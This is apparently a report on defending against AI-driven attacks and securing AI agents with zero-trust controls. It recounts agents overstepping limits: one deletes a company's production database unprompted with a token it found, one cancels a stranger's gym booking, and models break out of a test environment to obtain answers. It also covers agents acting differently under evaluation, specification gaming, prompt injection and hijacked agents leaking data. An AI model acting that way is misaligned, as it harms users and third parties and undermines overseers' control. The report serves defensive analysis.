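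Some of the most detailed evidence comes from attackers' carelessness. Google found autonomous exploit software on an open server. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, 1,608 of them still open to the public, and read the databases of 10 misconfigured ones. The count includes legitimate testers and leaves out systems behind a firewall. It also likely misses careful attackers, so the groups that researchers know best may be among the least skilled.

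| Publisher | Evidence | What it can miss | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of Claude | Attacks that use other models | AI models, including for defence |
| Google | Mandiant's clients, use of Gemini, attackers' exposed servers | Victims who call someone else | Cloud and security services |
| Microsoft | Activity in Microsoft's cloud | Events at a supplier before the sign-ins | Cloud and security products |
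| Amazon | Decoy systems | What agents did on real systems | Cloud services |
| Check Point | Exposed ARTEX control panels | Private installations | Security products |
| FBI and NCSC | Reports from victims and companies | Incidents that nobody reports | Nothing |
| AISI | Controlled tests | How real attackers and defenders behave | Nothing |

The companies that publish these reports profit when readers worry about attacks. Anthropic ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, and Google's November edition came with detection rules for its own security product. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* summarises the advice of an emergency meeting of more than 800 security chiefs and other specialists, then recommends a Fastly product for much of it. Readers should therefore give more weight to counts and dated events than to forecasts. The commercial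 interest doesn't make the facts false, and companies often publish awkward details, such as Claude's fabrications.

Government agencies are a useful check because they sell nothing, although they have budgets and laws to argue for. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC found in its review of the year to August 2026 that none of the AI use it had seen in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. CISA, which has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies and elsewhere but did not say how many, reached the same view on 30 November. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, it found that the frameworks exploit the same weaknesses in the same ways, but faster and against more organisations at once.

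### How the warnings travel

A warning helps most when it contains something a defender can search for, such as the network addresses an attacker used. The FBI sends out such details in short alerts and asks victims to send back what they find. Britain's NCSC runs Early Warning, a service that matches reports of suspicious activity to the organisations concerned. It matched and sent more than 50 million events in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, and notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises.

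CISA published a 33-page playbook for AI incidents in January 2025, after two exercises with companies and foreign partners. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes its checklist, which covers what happened, how someone detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. Sharing this information is voluntary. According to Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 June* (2026), the CISA division that coordinated with industry was closing by June 2026, and the council that gave this cooperation its legal basis had ended and had not been replaced. Pellera sells security services and had a reason to tell customers not to rely on the government, but the resignations and cuts of 2025 make its account plausible.

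Warnings that repeat one another can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. The FBI cited the ConnectWise compromise that Microsoft had investigated, and newspapers then cited the FBI, so a reader who sees the figure of 2,250 tenants in five places may have only one source for it.

### Patching, credentials and divided networks

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after a security fix. Once AI agents can make that comparison and write an attack unaided, customers have less time to install the fix, whether or not anyone knew of the flaw before. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and to disconnect from the internet any systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. CISA's directive 26-04 has federal agencies patch in order of risk, which is more realistic for an organisation with thousands of machines.

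Patching within hours is risky because an untested update can stop a business, just as an intruder can. The company with the invoice agent could install fixes for the operating system and the payment software quickly, but it should still test a new version of the agent's model before installing it. The vendor can help by sending security fixes separately from model changes. The NCSC doubts that manual patching can keep up in the long run, and wants makers to remove whole classes of flaw, as secure-by-design practice requires.

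Patches would not stop many of the attacks. The NCSC's guidance of 24 November says tools such as ARTEX mostly exploit default or leaked credentials, weak interfaces between programs and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The stolen ConnectWise credentials worked on fully patched systems because Microsoft's software was running as its customers had configured it.

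Faster attacks make it more important to limit a credential's lifetime, but the limit helps only if it is very short. The software company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials eight minutes after the initial infection, on average. If a thief takes a token at a random moment in its life and first uses it eight minutes later, a token that lasts a day will still work 99 per cent of the time and one that lasts an hour 87 per cent, so cutting the lifetime from a day to an hour does little. A 15-minute token will work 47 per cent of the time, and a five-minute token, like the one the invoice agent used to read a supplier's file, will never work.

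Short credential lifetimes also fail if the thief can issue new credentials. At ConnectWise's customers, the attackers planted some that would have lasted two years. A backup application may need to read a lot of data, but it doesn't need to create credentials or appoint administrators. Withholding those permissions would have kept the intruders from extending their access.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. It matters more against agents because they can try every stolen credential on every system they reach, as Claude did for GTG-1002. But Zero Energy had three separate parts, and both Astra models got through them. Such divisions delay an attacker, which helps little unless someone uses the extra time. Anthropic's engineers ask of each control whether it blocks an attacker or only slows one down. Segmentation inside one company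 also does not address the risk from a supplier with permission to sign in from outside.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, goes further in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). He wants organisations to justify every open service, supplier connection and long-lived credential, and to withdraw some altogether. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so a small firm with an obscure web application attracted little more than routine scans. Agents are cheap enough for attackers to examine everyone closely. Reducing access in this way is less convenient for staff, but unlike an alert, it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. "An alert can arrive in seconds," Roth says, but the decision to shut down a working system "can still take an hour".

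Responding within an hour may be enough to stop the fast intrusions that the FBI and Microsoft described, which took up to three hours to reach privileged access, but reading alerts the next morning would be too late. CISA therefore advises organisations to name in advance the people who may cut off a system. The NCSC suggests a cheaper source of early warning, decoy credentials and files that no employee has any reason to touch. Agents that act quickly rather than stealthily are likely to try them, and a login with a decoy credential is one of the few alerts clear enough for a system to act on without human approval.

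## The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents of May 2026

An organisation that runs AI agents has to worry about its own agents as well as those used by attackers. The main official advice on the subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA from the US and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Like the 2023 guidelines, the document is not binding.

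The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security rules rather than separately. They recommend more than 100 measures for the developers, vendors and operators of agents but don't rank the measures, so a small company has to work out for itself which to adopt first. They also suggest asking whether a job needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

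### Five kinds of risk

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials, or tricks the agent into using them, gets all of that access.

Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. Suppose an agent sorts customer-support requests and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges, and the agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can keep using those permissions afterwards to reach account functions, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

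Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways. An agent whose goal is to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. People can also exploit an agent's tendency to follow instructions. In the agencies' scenario, a malicious employee outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it can write to the whole file system.

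Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. If one agent invents a result, the next may accept it as fact and act on it. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can get a malicious tool selected by describing it persuasively. The agencies recommend plain tool descriptions in a standard format.

Accountability risks make it hard to find out what went wrong. Several agents may contribute to one mistaken payment, with the evidence scattered across their logs. Rerunning the request may not help, because the agents may act differently the second time.

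These kinds overlap. The support agent's problems came as much from excessive privilege and poor separation between systems as from bad configuration, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify failures.

### The procurement agent

The agencies' scenario for privilege risk resembles that of the invoice agent. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers, and an attacker uses it to approve payments. The agencies describe the attack and the controls in separate parts of the document, so the table matches them.

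| Stage of the attack | Control that would have stopped it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Least privilege, down to exact resources, operations and times | The agent could read contracts but not change them |
| It reviews the agent's permissions only once, at deployment | A decision point that checks every request against current policy | An outdated permission would stop working |
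| Other agents rely on the agent's output and trust its actions | Strict limits on handoffs between agents, and a second source for critical facts | A false approval would not spread |
| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses | A list of approved tools and versions, verified regularly | The agent would not use an altered version |
| The attacker uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments | Human approval for high-impact actions | The payment would wait for a manager |
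| The logs show a trusted agent at work, so nobody notices | Independent monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour and can pause the agent | Staff would find out sooner |

Some of these controls are weaker than others. A list of approved versions does little if the tool runs on its supplier's servers, where an attacker can alter it without changing the version number. If monitoring only raises an alert, the alert may come after the money has gone. Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker worked through the real agent and the log entries were accurate.

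Human approval is stronger, but in this case it depends on least privilege. A manager who compared the payment with the contract would find that they matched, because the attacker had changed the contract too. If the agent could not edit contracts, the manager would see the mismatch.

### What the agencies ask of zero trust

The agencies refer organisations to NIST's zero-trust model and adapt it to agents in five main ways.

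Developers should build each agent as a separate principal with its own identity, and with its own cryptographic keys or certificates to prove that identity to other agents and to every service it calls. The organisation should keep a register of its agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on it.

Credentials should expire when the job is complete. For a job that takes two minutes, this is stricter than a fixed limit of an hour or a day. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one, and should prove its identity before each privileged call.

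A central policy decision point should check identity and permission on every request while the agent runs. This would have protected the support agent, which relied on permissions from start-up. The update agent is harder to protect because it had permission to write to the file system, so the decision point would also have to consider who asked for the deletion. The agencies recommend checking the caller against a list of permitted groups.

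Agents should run in environments where they cannot write to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. A separate component, such as the enforcement point that handles the agent's requests, therefore has to record what the agent does. The agencies concede that these logs can be long and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

Finally, designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. This rule is sound because an agent that misclassifies a deletion as harmless will also fail to ask for approval. But the list has to stay short, because too many approvals can become "security theater", as the industry group CoSAI warns.

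Other recommendations rely on models to check models. The agencies suggest ranking the instructions in a prompt by priority, filtering inputs for injected text and having a second agent check new tasks against policy. These measures may reduce the number of successful attacks, but the second agent is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. The agencies say only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks.

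### PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database that the company's customers depended on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

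PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the event in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided, without being told to delete anything, that deletion was a reasonable step. It found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to send the command. The token was valid, so Railway's system ran the command, as it would have for any other program.

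PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it had it known the token could delete live data. The token gave access to everything in the account and did not expire quickly. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

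Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Crane reported that the backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and that the latest copy he could recover was three months old. Railway later recovered all of the data from disaster backups it keeps at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

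Crane blamed both the agent and Railway. PocketOS shares the responsibility because it left a powerful token where an agent could find it, but Railway's defaults made that mistake much more damaging. Railway's change is an example of secure-by-design practice.

Abdelwahab overstates the safety of Railway's newer connection for AI tools. It gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of actions, so, in his view, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". These limits apply only to agents that use that connection. An agent on a developer's laptop can still pick up an old token from a file, as this one did.

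### The gym waiting list

The second case also dates from April 2026 but became public only on 10 August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported it. A Melbourne man who works with AI had set up OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, he ran it on Claude Opus 4.6 and had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

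He asked the agent to book a popular gym class, and it reported that it had reserved places months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, explaining that it had been testing whether the system would permit this. It could not put the person back. It then wrote to the gym's software supplier, on his instructions, to report the flaw.

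According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the gym's website showed members limits that the underlying booking system did not enforce, and the system never checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking. The gym failed to apply zero trust, because its system trusted any request that reached it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack.

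The story rests largely on the man's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about it without saying why. The PocketOS case is better evidence, because the customer and the supplier both published accounts and agree on the main facts.

The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless cited the gym case as an example of the specification gaming that the May guidance describes. It advised people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when an agent deals with outside services or other users. It also warned companies with online services that agents might find and exploit their flaws quickly and on a large scale.

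| What the agencies ask for | PocketOS | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | Would have helped if the agent could use no other credential | No help, because the system let anyone cancel any booking |
| Short-lived credentials | Would probably have helped, since the token was an old one left on disk | No help |
| A decision on every request | Would have helped if it checked the action as well as the token | Would have helped, but only at the gym's end |
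| No write access to logs | No help | No help |
| Human approval, on terms the agent can't change | Would have helped if the agent couldn't get round it | Would have helped if it covered changes to other people's bookings |

In both cases the most dependable control belonged to someone other than the agent's user. PocketOS could have required approval inside Cursor, but the agent had the token and could have called Railway by another route. Railway could have held the deletion whatever route the agent took. The gym's supplier could have refused the cancellation with a single check. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that build or run agents, and they give less advice to companies whose services other people's agents will use.

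The gym case also shows a gap in accountability. The agencies ask organisations to settle legal responsibility for agents in their policies, but individuals have no such policies. According to IBTimes UK, the three Australian offences that cover this kind of conduct all require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. The man had only asked about a place in a class. No one has reported any charges.

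### The German and French principles

Nine months earlier, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, had published a joint paper applying zero trust to language models. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page dates the paper to 11 August 2025, although the paper's own page on the agency's site now carries a date in May 2026. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) mistakenly named the French data protection authority, CNIL, as the co-author.

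Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* sets out six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. It is voluntary, like the Five Eyes document, and does not prescribe particular technologies.

The two groups of agencies agree on most points. Both want narrow access rights, isolation, monitoring and human control over important decisions, and neither expects to filter out every attack. A later BSI guide, quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, says there is "no single bullet proof solution" to evasion attacks, which include prompt injection.

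The Five Eyes agencies advise against giving agents sensitive work at all. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), its summary of the joint paper, is less strict. It recommends human supervision of critical decisions, which leaves room for a language model to help make them. The Five Eyes guidance is also more specific, so an assessor could check whether each agent has its own key or whether credentials expire when the job ends.

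The Franco-German principles apply to any system that uses a large language model, including a chatbot that answers questions but takes no actions, whereas the Five Eyes guidance is mainly about agents. An organisation that uses both chatbots and agents would need the Franco-German principles, or something like them, for the chatbots.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The introduction to the Five Eyes document contains its most disputed advice, that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies advise this because the field is immature. Standards and security tools for agents are incomplete, rules for human staff don't always suit software, and failures can spread between connected agents in unpredicted ways.

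The agencies also admit that nobody can test agents reliably yet. Existing evaluations capture only part of real use, and their results can change with small differences in wording and from one scenario to another. Some agents also behave differently during evaluation. The agencies write that these limits make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security with confidence.

Even if the invoice agent processes 300 test invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A company with 200 invoices a day could then see two errors daily. This assumes that the real invoices resemble the test ones and that no attacker is writing them.

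The agencies do not use the word "only" consistently. In their conclusion they advise organisations to deploy agents gradually, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and much of the document concerns approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk work would rarely attempt. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again used the softer wording, encouraging organisations to adopt AI and to expand agents' autonomy as their confidence grew. It did so even while responding to a test in which OpenAI's models, with some of their safeguards off, broke out of their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers. The May advice most likely means that organisations should keep agents to low-risk work for now, without treating the limit as permanent.

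The agencies recommend agents for repetitive, well-defined tasks, but they define an agent partly by its ability to pursue goals that people have not fully specified. An ordinary program can often do a well-defined task more cheaply, and it does the same thing every time. Organisations that followed the advice strictly would therefore use agents mainly for the tasks that least require them.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which tasks are low-risk. Booking a gym class looks low-risk, as would most routine software repairs. In both cases the harm came from what the agent could reach, and nobody assessing the task alone would have foreseen it. PocketOS didn't know what its own token could do. The agencies say that an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier activities, but that is a limit on access, so the organisation has to find out what the agent can reach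 before it can call the task safe.

Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when security staff refuse to approve AI agents, employees connect them anyway, where nobody can monitor them or switch them off. He considers approving agents without controls no better, because it leads to incidents. He recommends that organisations ask four questions about each proposed use: what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the organisation can see its actions.

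The objection is plausible, but Clinton gives no figures for how often refusal has this effect, and his employer sells agents. Neither PocketOS nor the gym case supports it, since neither involved staff getting round a ban. The agencies also don't advise a ban. A company that quickly approves low-risk uses, as Clinton also recommends, removes much of the temptation to use unapproved agents. The objection is stronger for finance, legal and personnel work, where "only low-risk" amounts to a refusal and staff may have the most tedious documents to handle. Unapproved agents there would also be missing from the agencies' register, because an agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee.

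One of Clinton's tests is too lenient. He writes that if an agent reads no untrusted content, its agent-specific risk is "near zero" and the organisation should move quickly. No account of the PocketOS deletion mentions an attacker or planted text. The agent did the damage unprompted, so an organisation that asked only whether it read untrusted content could have approved it. Asking his question about the possible damage would have revealed the risk, provided somebody had found the token. Clinton also recommends removing dangerous actions, such as deletion, from an agent's list of tools, but he acknowledges that coding agents and browser agents can find other ways to do the same thing.

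Clinton's best evidence supports the agencies' caution. Anthropic used an agent to help with security incidents by reading logs, posting messages and drafting reports. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause and, because no human had arrived yet, asked another agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic has since made such requests routine. But the agent's behaviour had changed although its task and permissions had not, so an organisation that classes an agent as low-risk has to reconsider after every model upgrade. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit an agent's access and actions, whatever the current model seems capable of.

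The agencies recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more freedom, although they consider the available evaluations unreliable. A company can instead base that decision on the worst outcome it could accept. Suppose it lets an invoice agent approve payments of up to £200 to existing suppliers, with a maximum of 25 a day, and the payment system enforces both limits. The agent can then lose at most £5,000 a day, or £10,000 if staff take two days to notice, however badly the model behaves. The company can decide whether to accept that loss without knowing the agent's error rate.

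The same method works poorly for confidential information. A daily limit does not make it acceptable to leak even one employee's medical records, and nobody can reverse the leak. The agencies' advice to keep agents away from sensitive material is therefore more persuasive than their advice to restrict them to low-risk tasks, at least where a person can undo an agent's mistakes and a fixed limit caps the losses.

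## Google's Beyond Zero: a decision for every action

Google proposes making a separate access decision for every action on every piece of data. A daily limit can cap an agent's payment losses, but it can't make it safe for the agent to open the wrong confidential document. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) set out the design in May 2026, when both writers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It presents the design as the next step after BeyondCorp, which ended Google's reliance on a trusted internal network.

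BeyondCorp decides whether someone may use an application. According to Valente and Zalewski, this approach assumes a human user working at human speed. They consider access to a whole application too much to trust an agent with.

Beyond Zero is a smaller change from the NIST model, which already treats every data source as a resource, grants access one session at a time and can take behaviour into account. Its main addition is AI that keeps the information behind access decisions up to date and investigates suspicious activity as it happens.

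### The four parts

The first part, autonomous governance, builds a model of the organisation that records who each person and agent is, how sensitive each document is, and who is working on what. AI extracts these facts from personnel records, project-management systems and past patterns of use. It might note that an employee's current assignment needs data on customers A, B and C only. The system does this in advance because a language model is too slow to consult when a request arrives.

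Event intake collects activity records from servers and employees' computers. The records from employees' computers include browser state, opened files and running programs. For agents, the system also collects prompts, plans and tool use.

The reasoning engine uses all this to allow, deny or challenge a request. A fast check applies policies to facts the system has already prepared. For example, it can block a support worker from opening a VIP's record. Slower analysis looks for patterns, such as someone opening 500 per cent more files than their colleagues. Its findings affect later decisions, including those in other applications.

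Doubtful cases go to the challenge infrastructure. A challenge might require the user to explain a request, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. Containment is more severe and withdraws some or all of the user's access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed the user and their manager.

### A floor of fixed rules

Valente and Zalewski call the fixed rules the floor, and the AI adds checks when an action looks unusual or risky. The fixed rules remain because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify.

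Google demonstrated the value of such rules in August with a customer-support agent, described in Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026). A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000, and a limit enforced outside the model blocks the payment. An instruction in the agent's prompt would have been weaker, because the customer might persuade the model to ignore it. But the limit can't stop an undeserved $149 refund, so a person or a model has to judge whether the customer is due one.

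If the AI can only add restrictions, a mistaken or manipulated model leaves the organisation no less protected than its fixed rules would. But Valente and Zalewski expect that a mature system could also remove a restriction, by skipping the security-key check for someone who turns up at the usual time and place. An attacker who fooled that system could avoid the check, so an organisation copying the design should not let the model waive checks on sensitive data.

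### SalesGenie

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an internal agent that is allowed to read sales reports. An employee prompts it, and it tries to open a strategic planning document in Google Drive.

1. The BeyondCorp check finds that both SalesGenie and the employee have valid identities and approved machines, and that both may read sales reports. It allows the request.
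2. Beyond Zero looks up the employee's work. They handle only financial-services accounts in the Northeast, and their risk score is up because they have recently tried to open material unrelated to their assignment.
3. It looks up the document, which has the highest classification because someone could use it for insider trading. Normally only the strategy and finance teams open it.
4. A policy requires a matching work assignment for any document with that classification. The employee has none, so the system issues two challenges. The employee has to confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
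5. A slower analysis goes through the employee's recent activity. In the example it finds signs that they have been trying to take data out. The employee fails the challenges, and the system cuts off their access.

The policy in step 4 is a fixed rule that relies on information from the AI. If the AI had wrongly classed the document as routine, the rule would not have applied.

The example also understates what the older approach can do. If the owners had shared the document only with the strategy and finance teams, Drive would have blocked the request without AI. Valente and Zalewski consider ordinary permission lists too coarse, and such lists do go out of date as people change jobs. Beyond Zero would therefore help most where an organisation has lost track of its permissions.

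The first challenge would help against prompt injection. If an employee had asked for regional sales figures and the system asked whether they meant the agent to open a strategy paper, they would probably say no. The challenge would fail if they approved the request without reading it.

### What Google has reported since

The paper describes a design but gives no outcome data, such as figures for attacks stopped, legitimate requests refused or delays to users. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) wrote in *Going Beyond Zero* on 27 July that early internal prototypes and deployments were "showing improved access abuse detection", but they gave no numbers. They promised more papers with data from Google's use of the system. Google had set no dates for these papers by September, according to InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), and no results have appeared since.

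InfoQ quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google has not built all the components. BeyondCorp also began as a short statement of intent. Other companies rent many of their applications, and can't impose a decision on every action unless the vendor lets an outside system make that decision. Google largely avoids this problem because it writes much of its own software.

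Google is starting to put such decisions into its own products. From 1 February 2027, AI agents that use Gmail, Drive and other Workspace services will have to connect through new interfaces that check each request against the organisation's rules. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that these interfaces will ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, such as sending email or changing who can see a file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* reports that Google is making the change because the older interfaces date from a time when a valid token "implied user intent". Ordinary programs can keep using the older interfaces, so the change may not stop an agent that finds an ordinary program's token, as the PocketOS agent did.

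### An authorised agent outside its task

SalesGenie's valid identity did not show whether it should open the document. Access checks are still necessary, but they normally establish only who is making a request and whether that identity may take this kind of action, not whether the action belongs to the task. An agent's permissions usually cover more than any one task needs, so a misled agent can take any action within them and still pass the checks.

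Li and colleagues, who built the monitoring system for supercomputers, call this threat the "hijacked authorized agent". The computing centre has to allow the agent's encrypted traffic to the language model that runs it, and a hijacked agent can send data out in that traffic. Planted instructions could reach the agent through a shared data file, a temporary folder that two users' jobs share, or a compromised tool. Several hijacked agents could also cooperate, each doing something that looks harmless.

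Li and colleagues compared their system with four existing kinds of defence on recordings of the same attacks. Monitoring outgoing data, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks. Analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none. Their system caught the cooperating agents because it compares activity across the cluster and raises an alert when one agent reads a file that another has recently written.

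On a typical run, each hijacked agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time the system detected it. That is very little scientific data, but 50 bytes is enough for a password. Reporting ten times a second instead of once cut the typical detection time from half a second to a twentieth of a second. It took about 11 times as much processing, which was still under half a per cent of the machine's capacity.

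Unlike Beyond Zero, these behavioural checks have published test results, but the tests were small. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and ran each one three times. The system raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. It acts after a violation, whereas Beyond Zero is meant to stop some actions beforehand. It also depends on an accurate profile of what each agent may do. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task, but Li and colleagues want a person to review it where security matters most.

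Some of this needs no AI. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that common rule engines keep no history, so they have no good way to stop an agent from sending anything outside after it has read confidential material. Tallam's design keeps a record of the session that fixed rules can refer to, and a prototype of its rule engine takes less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam has not tested the full design with working agents.

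### Should a model make the decision?

One commenter quoted by InfoQ argues that AI should not control access because zero trust is deterministic and AI is not. The argument for using a model is that rules can't anticipate everything, and the people who would otherwise decide aren't very good at making these decisions.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, compared decisions by language models and people on whether phone apps could use the camera, contacts or location. They collected 14,682 decisions, along with short statements of users' privacy preferences. The models agreed with the majority of users in up to 86 per cent of cases, but agreement with some individuals was as low as 27 per cent. When users reconsidered cases where they had disagreed with the model, they preferred its choice 49 per cent of the time. The researchers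 estimated the models' overall success at between 79 and 99 per cent, depending on the type of request, but they assumed that no app would try to fool the model.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the coding agent used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file, and that users stopped paying attention. In August 2026 the company gave most customers a default classifier that checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Backslash Security cites less favourable figures from Anthropic, in which the classifier missed 17 per cent of the actions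 that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of legitimate ones.

These studies compare a model with people, many of whom approve almost everything. Where an organisation can write a fixed rule, the model has to perform better than that rule to be worth using.

### Agentic-ZTA

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, made that comparison. They built NIST's policy decision point out of AI agents, with one coordinating eight specialists. The specialists for identity, certificates and threats can each veto a request. If none does, others assess matters such as the device's condition and the access policy. Each specialist gives a trust score *s* between 0 and 1 and states its confidence *c*. Ordinary software then calculates a weighted average:

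T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + …)

The system grants access if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.85 for a classified area.

The test used 160 invented requests on a simulated military network shared by several countries. Half were legitimate, and the rest had clear faults, such as failed login checks, outdated software or a certificate in use in two places. The researchers ran the same requests through a conventional program that applied the same policies as fixed rules.

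| | AI agents | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Proper requests refused | 5 | 0 |
| Improper requests allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Time for one decision | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.0007 seconds |

The paper's breakdown adds up to 82 proper and 78 improper requests instead of 80 of each. Its reported percentages fit if two of the figures for correct decisions were swapped, and the number of errors is the same either way.

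The agents were slow partly because they all shared one copy of Llama 3.1 on a machine without a graphics processor. A batch of 50 requests took 82 minutes. Faster hardware would help, but it would have to make decisions tens of thousands of times faster to match the speed of the rules.

Roy and colleagues argue that agents could still recognise new threats that no rule covers. This is the best reason to use a model, but their test can't support it because the rules covered every fault tested. They also note that changing a sharing policy changed the agents' decisions without any reprogramming, but editing a rule would have had the same effect.

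The scoring also has a weakness common to weighted totals, since the specialist that checks the access policy can't veto a request. In the paper's example, a drone asks to write data and all four specialists give a score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. If the policy specialist, the last of the four, had scored the request 0, T would have been 2.35 ÷ 3.30, or 0.71. That is too low for a classified area but above the paper's threshold of 0.70 for a less sensitive one, so the drone could gain access against policy. A fixed floor like the one in Beyond Zero prevents this if it includes the access policy.

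A model can also write the rules and leave ordinary software to apply them, which makes decisions fast and repeatable, but the model may write the rules badly. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote rules in a single attempt got wrong 62.5 per cent of the policies meant to refuse access. Some errors gave every nurse permissions meant only for "the assigned nurse". The faulty rules ran without an error message, so a person has to test what they refuse as well as what they allow.

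### Wrong refusals and a misled judge

When every action needs a decision, small error rates add up over a task. If an agent needs 50 actions to finish a task, and the judge wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of legitimate actions, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 18 per cent. At Agentic-ZTA's rate of 5 in 80, the chance is 96 per cent. Both figures assume that the errors are independent.

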